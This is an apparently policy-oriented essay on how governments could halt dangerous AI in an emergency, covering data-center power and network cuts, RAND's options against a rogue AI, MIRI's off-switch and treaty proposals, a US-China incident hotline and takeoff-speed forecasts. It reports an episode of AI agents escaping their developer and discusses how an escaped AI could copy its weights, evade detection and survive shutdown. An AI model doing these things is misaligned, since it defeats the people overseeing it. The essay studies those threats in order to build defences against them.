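Cutting power can shut down an entire data center, as happened in South Korea in October 2022. Batteries caught fire in a data center south of Seoul, and the operator cut power to the building so that firefighters could use water safely. About 32,000 servers used by Kakao, which runs the country's most popular messaging app, stopped working. Kakao needed more than five days to restore all its services.

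A cooperative operator could shut down an AI site more gently. Its engineers would save any needed work, turn off the servers, and disable the backup generators before the utility disconnected the site from the grid. If the operator refused, officials would need legal authority to enter, electricians who could work safely at the site's voltage, and up-to-date plans of the site. They would be unlikely to assemble all this within hours unless they had prepared. SB 6 requires only equipment to disconnect a site from the grid, whereas the failed British amendment would have required operators to install whatever they needed to obey a full shutdown order.

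### Isolating one site from the network

Disconnecting a site from the network does less damage than cutting its power. The machines keep running, so investigators can examine their memory, and engineers can usually restore the connection quickly. OpenAI did this on a smaller scale in July, when it cut outbound access for the affected research jobs.

The operator can often block outside traffic at its own routers within minutes. Without the operator's help, officials would have to contact every company that provides a connection. Large sites usually have several fiber lines from different carriers, which enter the building at separate points so that one accident can't cut them all. Many also have private lines to the company's other data centers and a separate connection for maintenance. The site would stay online if officials missed any of these connections. American carriers might also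 want a legal order first, and the Communications Act lets the government close wired networks only during a war or the threat of one.

Officials need to isolate a data center quickly if they fear that someone, or the AI itself, will copy the model's weights to computers elsewhere. At 100 gigabits per second, a plausible speed for a large data center, a one-terabyte file takes 80 seconds to send. Officials should therefore cut the network before the power and avoid announcing either step in advance.

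Cutting a data center's network access can also make it harder to manage and restore, as happened at Facebook in October 2021. A faulty command during maintenance disconnected the company's data centers from one another and from the internet, and its services were down for about six hours. Engineers couldn't reach the equipment remotely, and security measures slowed them down when they arrived in person. They also had to restore services gradually, because a sudden jump in power use could have damaged electrical systems. A planned disconnection would need staff already on site or a protected connection that only responders could use.

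A training run can continue after a data center loses its outside network connection. If the training data and software are stored on site, the chips mainly need to communicate with one another, which they do over the internal network. Reinforcement learning can also continue if the practice tasks run on site, though tasks that need the live internet would fail. An isolated site could therefore finish training a more capable model, although nobody outside could use it until someone restored a connection or carried the weights out.

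Training runs that span several sites are more vulnerable to network cuts. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers, which had to exchange updates during training. Cutting the links between sites would probably stall such a run. But engineers could restart it from a checkpoint at a single site, where it would run more slowly, unless officials also stopped the computers there.

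### Shutting down a country's internet, or everyone's

If copies of a dangerous model were already running in many places, a government might consider shutting down the whole internet. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered the country's main internet providers to disconnect during mass protests. Most of the country's networks went offline within about an hour, but one provider stayed online for several more days, and some Egyptians got online by dialing foreign providers. The shutdown lasted five days, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated its direct cost at $90 million or more. The United States has far more networks than Egypt and depends on them much more heavily.

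The most detailed assessment of a global shutdown is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from RAND, an American research organization. It considers three methods.

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic. The United States would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based elsewhere.
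- Officials could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which helps computers translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States, so this is politically the easiest route. But other computers keep copies of the records, and most lookups might work for about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.
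- Workers could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would carry some of the rest.

Any of these measures might slow a spreading AI system, but none would remove the copies already running. The people trying to find those copies would also lose internet access, as would hospitals, banks and power companies. Cloud providers might find it harder to suspend the accounts the AI was using.

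### RAND's last resorts

A global internet shutdown is one of three options in Vermeer's study, which covers only measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread across the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent threat to humanity and the US government.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Even then the result would be uncertain, because ordinary buildings provide some shielding. A building with metal siding and no windows can reduce the field's strength tenfold. The plan would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt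 people, and if other nuclear powers did not mistake it for an attack. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold.

The remaining option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter restrained enough to stay under human control might lose to an opponent without restraints. Its one advantage would be that its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But releasing another self-spreading program during a loss-of-control emergency could easily cause a second emergency.

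Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore most important. His argument is persuasive for that scenario but applies much less to an emergency like July's, when the agents were apparently still running on OpenAI's own chips. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, and notes that they would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if officials knew where the targets were.

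### Is power the most dependable place to act?

The case for cutting power is strongest for a large training run at a known site. Even an AI system that interferes with software controls needs electricity to run. Outsiders could also use the utility's meter and the generators' exhaust as evidence of whether the site was still operating, without relying on the developer's word.

That evidence is weaker for a model that has already been trained. A server with eight advanced chips draws around 10 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of what a 100-megawatt site uses. A few servers could run one copy of a large model on a small generator, and nobody watching the site's total power use would notice.

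The collateral damage from cutting off a data center depends mostly on who else uses it. A data center built to train one company's models may have few other customers, but AI services offered to the public often run in cloud data centers that banks, hospitals and government agencies also use. In October 2025, a software fault in Amazon's Virginia cloud region disrupted payment apps, several British banks and the UK tax authority's website, although the data centers never lost power.

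Hospital outages can last much longer than the failures that cause them. In July 2022 a heatwave knocked out both data centers of Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust. Staff went back to paper records and postponed some treatment. Restoring all the systems took weeks. Hospitals with copies of their systems in another region would suffer less, but a government that cut power to a whole cluster of data centers might disable the copies as well.

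Cutting power is a good last step at a dedicated AI training campus, provided that someone can also disable the backup supply. At a shared cloud site, it would usually be better for the provider to disconnect the AI servers and leave everything else running. If the provider couldn't do that, officials would have to weigh the harm from the model against the harm a shutdown would do to hospital patients and others who depend on the site, probably without knowing who those people were.

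Regulators could make that choice easier by requiring, before a site opens, separate electrical circuits for AI servers, a current list of customers whose work is critical to safety, and a tested way to move that work elsewhere. Separate circuits would cost much less to include in the many data centers not yet built than to add to existing ones.

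## Halting AI work in several countries at once

If a dangerous model is running at one known data center, the government that controls the site can act alone. A national order achieves much less when several developers are about to reach a dangerous capability, because stopping one leaves the others running. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they think a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

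Fear of being overtaken also discourages governments from stopping their own companies, just as it led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause alone. For both governments and companies, the risk of being overtaken is a much stronger argument against a long halt than against a halt of a few days.

Barnett and Scher suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the United States could halt first and use its lead to negotiate. Giving up months of progress would show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. The negotiators would have to be quick, though, whereas the START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks.

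### An off switch built in advance

Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. MIRI wants a global halt that could last for decades, but for now it asks governments only to build the technical, legal and institutional "off switch" that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments could choose how long to use it and which kinds of AI work to halt. A first version might cover only the United States.

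Like any emergency shutdown, MIRI's off switch has to work within hours, but it also has to last for years. Barnett and Scher imagine officials containing an emergency, then pausing AI development for months or years, and finally settling on a long moratorium.

MIRI argues that people can support building an off switch without agreeing that anyone should use it. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. The monitoring an off switch would need could also help against terrorists, so it might appeal to officials who don't worry about superintelligence.

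The off switch would be controversial. Governments would have to track chips and send inspectors into data centers before anyone had decided to stop anything, so companies would bear costs immediately. Opponents of a halt might also reasonably fear that being able to impose one would make it more likely. Barnett and Scher regard winning over decision makers as the hardest part. They also list the off switch's detailed design among about 400 open research questions, so it is not yet a complete plan.

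### What the off switch would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 measures and grades how ready the technology is. Fifteen face no technological obstacle, twelve need significant work, and eight have no working prototype. The grades don't measure political feasibility. Limiting the release of open-weight models, for example, gets the top grade, although many developers would oppose it.

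The table covers the main measures that could directly restrict AI work.

| Measure | What it could stop | What it depends on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments | Secret clusters bought from normal suppliers | Sales records from manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Move chips into declared data centers | Training at unknown sites | Finding the chips first | Medium |
| Inspect and monitor data centers | Banned work at known sites | Access for inspectors, some of them foreign | High |
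| Limit the links between chips | Large training runs | Control of the site's network equipment | High |
| Monitor chips with software | Banned work by cooperative operators | Owners who don't tamper with it | Low |
| Build location and use controls into chips | Use of smuggled or moved chips | New hardware | Low |
| Make chips that can only run finished models | Training on new chips | New designs, and a ban on other chips | Medium |
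| Restrict chipmaking equipment and materials | New chip factories outside the agreement | Cooperation from a few supplier countries | Medium |
| Close chip factories | Growth in computing power | Satellite images and electricity data | High |
| Secure model weights | Theft of models | Defenses that can resist foreign intelligence services | Medium |
| Limit open-weight releases | New downloadable models | Laws in every country with capable developers | High |
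| Ban research into more efficient training | Progress that needs fewer chips | A workable definition, and monitoring of researchers | Medium |
| Restrict consumer computers | Dangerous work on home machines | Control over a huge number of private owners | Low |

Another group of measures, including mandatory reports, outside tests, resident auditors, whistleblowers and espionage, would let officials see what developers are doing. They would not stop AI work by themselves, but they could supply the evidence that justifies a halt.

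Slowing the links between chips is one of the more useful ideas because it can block a large training run while existing services continue.

Closing chip factories would not halt AI work in an emergency, because the chips already in data centers would keep working. New production is easier to control because few companies make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Rival governments could each check from outside that a factory had closed.

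For emergencies, the paper suggests stricter identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online job sites, which would make it harder for an escaped AI system to earn money and rent chips. It also recommends automatic cut-offs in stock markets and power grids, so that a failure caused by AI doesn't spread. Governments could adopt both measures without a treaty.

### MIRI's draft agreement

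Campaigners have been drafting treaties of this kind for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues' draft also borrows from them, and it has fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

The United States and China would lead the proposed agreement and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run the inspections, and any council member could veto that body's decisions. In the proposal, nearly every other country is expected to join, partly under pressure from the two leaders and partly because outsiders would lose access to AI chips.

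The rules depend on how many computing operations a training run uses:

- above 10^24, training is banned;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, training needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and can use only approved methods;
- below 10^22, anyone can train a model without permission;
- further training of models that already exist is banned above 10^23.

The draft's main limit on training computation is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were over the limit. The draft sets the limit low because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

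To enforce these limits, the draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The number comes from a simple calculation. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 useful training operations a second, so:

training time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 10^15)

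Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters would reach these totals much sooner, so the proposed schedule for finding them is shorter.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the banned level | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
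| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The first steps look fast partly because their deadlines are counted from the day the agreement takes effect. The draft assumes that governments would already be tracking every cluster of more than 1,000 chips by then. It also gives conflicting deadlines for the smallest clusters. Its main text gives countries 120 days to find and declare everything above the 16-chip limit, but its appendix allows two years. Secure controls built into chips would take another two to five years to develop, so human inspectors would have to do much of the work until then.

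### Inspections and enforcement

Inspectors at declared sites could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of a company's computing work to check that the company had described it honestly. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

The draft gives the technical body one power that resembles a shutdown. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behavior, the body could order a pause in one training run or a whole class of them. Its director could also immediately tighten the limits for up to 30 days. These powers could work quickly at a monitored site, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision.

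Suspected secret sites are harder to check. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. But the council can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, a practice the draft encourages.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a country could sabotage another's AI project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the other parties to the agreement would promise not to retaliate. These measures would apply even to countries that never signed. The paper cites Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

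These precedents involve a country without nuclear weapons. Bombing a data center in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so threats of force between the two countries that matter most would not be very credible. The agreement would hold only if both governments believed that superintelligence threatened their own countries too.

### Could a country cheat?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 or more H100 chips from their buildings, power lines and heat. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite hard to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need less than a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment. An ordinary factory could disguise that much power use.

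The paper also estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One percent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days. But exceeding the limit is far from enough to build superintelligence. The same chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

Small secret clusters become more dangerous as training methods improve. According to an estimate cited in the paper, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, a job that takes 1,000 chips today would take 37 in three years and 12 in four, which is below the draft's limit. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips that work together as one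 cluster, even if they are in different buildings.

The plan would also ban research into distributed training and more efficient methods in general. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. But the paper acknowledges that a handful of people with ordinary computers could still make an important discovery in secret. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because ideas, unlike chips, can spread without leaving a trace.

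The draft mostly does not restrict inference, the running of finished models, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Developers now use their models extensively for that work, so a halt today would have to restrict what finished models do as well as the training of new ones. According to the draft, waiting would make monitoring more invasive and perhaps impossible.

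Cheating matters less if the emergency halt is short. The United States and China hosted about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's 2025 data. If both governments ordered their largest sites to stop for a week, a few hidden clusters could make little progress before the order ended. The governments would need a list of large sites, some way to confirm that the other side had stopped, and an agreed time to restart, but they would not need to track every group of 16 chips.

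### Concentrated power and lost benefits

If two governments controlled the world's AI chips, they could abuse that power by using the inspection system to spy on companies or by calling inconvenient research dangerous. Every other country would depend on decisions it couldn't veto.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivaled power. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close and controllable. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because the world would be accepting a concentration of power now to prevent one that might never happen.

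The restart rules make this problem worse. The agreement has no end date, and every council member must consent to any amendment. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the ban in place after everyone else thought AI was safe. The suggested condition for lifting the ban is that researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the exact test is undecided.

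A long halt would also delay medical and scientific advances that might come from more capable models. The draft reduces these delays by letting people keep using existing models and by exempting specialized systems, such as those for medicine and self-driving cars. It can't prevent them all, because general-purpose models may be the best tools for some scientific problems. The paper proposing the agreement acknowledges that it would give up some benefits, hurt the AI industry and surrender the American lead.

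Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on the size of the risk. The authors argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and they report that many experts put the risk at around that level. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The result is alarming, but most respondents gave a lower figure.

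### Three other strategies

Barnett and Scher compare the off switch with three alternatives and rate the risks of each.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

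The ratings are the authors' own judgments, and they favor the off switch. The authors seem to have rated it as if governments will build it and it will work, although they list its difficulty as a drawback. If the attempt failed, the world might face roughly the same risks as under light regulation.

In a US national project, the government would take charge of American AI development and try to reach superintelligence first. This would solve many of the problems with a domestic shutdown. Officials would already know where the models were running, and they could stop them without needing a law that applied to a private company. But trying to get there first would also give officials strong reasons to dismiss a warning. Other countries might try to sabotage the project or start their own.

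Light regulation leaves most decisions to companies. It is the easiest strategy to adopt, brings economic benefits soonest and is less likely to provoke rivals. Some supporters want to manage the dangers by investing heavily in defensive technology, such as better cybersecurity. MIRI doubts this would be enough, because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against. It also expects governments to intervene more as AI becomes militarily important, and the June order against Anthropic supports that prediction. But under light regulation, officials would have to keep improvising when they intervene, as they did in June.

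The fourth strategy is deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It needs no treaty, and it is the only one of the four strategies that could stop a training run against the wishes of the run's own government if that government had not already agreed to inspections.

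Deterrence works only if countries can see and reach one another's projects. Laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies, which is a hard balance to maintain. A government could also mistake a harmless training run for a dangerous one and attack it. Deterrence would also do little to prevent accidents, since developers who don't expect to lose control of a model have no reason to be deterred.

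### The line between Washington and Beijing

A quick way for the two governments to talk would help under any of these strategies, and they have begun to set one up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, on September 20, 2026, and the talks produced a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

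Five days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but used the term "AI" instead. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the channel isn't limited to the far more capable systems that worry MIRI.

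The announcements do not commit either country to halt any AI work. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two leaders also seem to see the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

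In mid-November, the United States and China were still developing the alert channel and also planned to share methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Another round of talks was due that month.

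A hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American AI agent broke into Chinese power companies, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington quickly explained what had happened. A hotline could also speed up a shutdown, because Chinese officials can probably cut off a data center within hours once an American warning identifies it as the source of an attack. But a government can't warn anyone about an incident it doesn't understand, so a hotline would have been useless in July until OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

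A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. The United States and Russia have exchanged test messages over their hotline every hour for decades. Regular tests between the United States and China would show that the equipment worked and that someone was on duty at both ends, though they wouldn't guarantee an answer in a crisis.

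## How long building a lever would take, compared with an AI takeoff

The hotline is one of many parts that governments haven't finished. If an emergency started tomorrow, officials would have to build the missing parts during it. Supporters of building a shutdown lever in advance argue that this would take too long, because AI capabilities could rise from manageable to overwhelming before Congress had passed a law. Whether they are right depends on how long the building would take, for which past events give fairly good evidence, and how fast a takeoff might be, about which experts disagree enormously.

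### How long each part takes to build

| Missing part | Likely time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An order to a cooperative developer | Hours | June 12: letter at 5:21 p.m., models offline by about 10 p.m. |
| A list of the largest sites and whom to call | Days to weeks | A rough guess; a few companies do most frontier training |
| A search for every copy of one model | Ten days | OpenAI in July |
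| A plan for a state shutdown power | About two months | California's order in September and report in November |
| A new federal law | Six weeks, or much longer | USA PATRIOT Act; AI Kill Switch Act not passed after 135 days |
| Rules that make companies prepare | 90 days after the law | Deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Outside inspectors who know a company's systems | About eleven weeks | A 2026 review of Anthropic |
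| Controls in most AI chips | About five years | Two years to design, three to outnumber old chips |
| An arms-control treaty | Up to nine years | START |

The time needed to get legal authority varies most. In June it took hours because the Commerce Department already had an export law it could stretch to cover the situation. If no existing law stretched far enough, Congress would have to pass a new one, which it can do very quickly when nobody doubts there is an emergency. In March 1933, with banks closed across the country, it passed the Emergency Banking Act in one day. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

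The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was alarming, but it killed nobody and didn't produce that kind of agreement. By December 5, the AI Kill Switch Act had been before Congress for 135 days and had not passed. California's plan also still needs legislation.

A law might pass faster if AI companies supported it. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something similar days before the June order. Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessments showed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favoritism.

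Even after the AI Kill Switch Act passed, its parts would take effect at different times. The U.S. House text sets no waiting period for emergency orders, so the secretary could apparently issue one the day the president signed the law. The secretary could also subpoena documents to help establish who was running what. But the rule requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut down would not be due for another 90 days, so in the meantime an order might reach a company that couldn't carry it out.

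The 90 days may be optimistic too. In March 2022 Congress told CISA, the agency that would write the shutdown rule, to write a rule on reporting cyberattacks, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. An agency can skip public comment in an emergency, but it would still have to work out technical requirements for systems that the companies understand better than it does.

Some of the technical parts of a shutdown lever already exist inside AI companies. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and its system screens every action before an agent carries it out, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. That system could presumably refuse every action, which would quickly stop agents on the main platform but not those running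 elsewhere.

Verification takes longer because outsiders have to learn how a company works. In the best recent example, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They were measuring the pace of research, which is harder than checking whether one model is running. But Anthropic had let them in, and shutdown inspectors might face a company that wanted to keep them out.

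International arrangements vary even more than laws in how long they take. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August. They moved quickly because the crisis had badly frightened both governments and the hotline didn't require either of them to give up any weapons. The START treaty took nine years because it required both countries to reduce their nuclear arsenals.

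### Work that can happen at the same time

Officials could start some parts before finishing others. While Congress debated a law, the administration could compile contacts, ask developers to look for every copy of their models, and send inspectors to companies that agreed to admit them. Utilities could work out how to disconnect the largest sites. The binding rule would have to wait for the law, as would inspections of companies that didn't consent.

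Suppose the law takes 6 weeks, the rule another 13, the list 2, and training inspectors 11. Done one after another, these would take 32 weeks. They would take 19 if the list and the training were finished while the law and rule were still in progress. Spending more on inspectors wouldn't shorten the 19 weeks, but drafting the rule before Congress voted could shorten them considerably.

Chip controls and a treaty would take more than a year to put in place, even with as much work as possible done in parallel. Officials building a lever during a crisis would therefore have to rely on orders to companies, physical disconnection and human inspectors.

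### Hours, months or decades

Most estimates of takeoff speed start from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research. From then on, better AI does more research, which produces better AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the fastest well-known estimate in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point shoot up over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He reasoned that an AI able to rewrite its own software could use each improvement to find the next one, without waiting for new people or factories. He also pointed to evolution as evidence that a modest change in an AI's design might produce a huge jump in ability. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have a similar design, yet humans can do vastly more. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small discoveries spread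 across many organizations, and that one project is unlikely to outrun all the others.

A takeoff within hours looks unlikely because today's models improve mainly through training runs that take weeks on enormous clusters. An AI can't go through ten generations in a day if each one takes a month to train. Nobody has ruled out a takeoff that fast, though, and an AI might still find ways to get much more out of the weights it already has, for example by organizing many copies of itself better.

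Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization, modeled a slower version of the same process in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and that the number of chips stayed fixed, so all further progress came from better software. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, but only about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

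Their result depends heavily on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which they measure with r. Each time the total research effort ever spent on AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles r times. If r is above 1, the extra research done by AI outweighs the growing difficulty, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Their central estimate is 1.2, so a fairly small error could mean that progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

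The best argument for a takeoff lasting years is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the same computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data on staff and computing at four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, companies could easily replace computing power with more research labor, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly do so at all. We can't yet tell from the data which version is right.

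Others expect AI to change the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses and public services adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is a good argument about the economy, but it has little bearing on an emergency inside a laboratory, because a developer can use a new model in its own research long before any hospital buys it.

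### What the measurements from 2026 add

Until this year, almost no data existed from a company where AI does much of the research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to KSL. AI and people worked together on more than 90 percent of the research, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

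The 26 percent figure is a useful measure of how far automation has gone, but not of how fast research is moving. Suppose Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole. According to The Decoder, human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The 26 percent figure also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is more reliable as evidence of a trend than as an exact share.

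METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured speed more directly. It concluded that, on tasks where success is well defined, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

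This is the best estimate available, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

The speed-up arrived sooner than some people in the field expected. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that AI might double the overall pace of research within the next year or so, once it made individual researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the productivity gain needed for that doubling at about five times, and Anthropic had implied a figure closer to 40. Because these estimates differ by a factor of about ten, nobody can predict a takeoff's speed from staff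 surveys with much confidence.

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, to rewrite its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

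They reached 2027 by several methods. A straight-line projection of AI's judgment about which research to pursue gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027. An exponential projection of how much staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. These estimates aren't independent, since they rely heavily on data from one company.

Those dates are for when a takeoff might begin. To estimate how long it would last, Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence follows in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. The *AI 2027* scenario also had about a year between full automation of coding and superintelligence. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff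 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In August the AI Futures Project began to account for the time needed to train each new AI model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. In a quarter of his simulations, one of its forecasters also assumed that AI would take at least six months to go from automating coding to matching top experts at nearly everything. He did this to allow for delays that the forecasting model might have left out.

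These forecasts are unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The latest revision was bigger. Before METR's report, under even the group's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the report implied was less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues want a pause in frontier development, and they warn that they wrote quickly and may have made errors.

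However, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world politics, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Governments could reasonably plan for a takeoff of about a year and treat six months as a real possibility.

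### A worked example

A simple model shows how the two clocks interact. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes d months, and each later doubling takes a fraction k of the time that the previous one took. The time needed for n doublings is:

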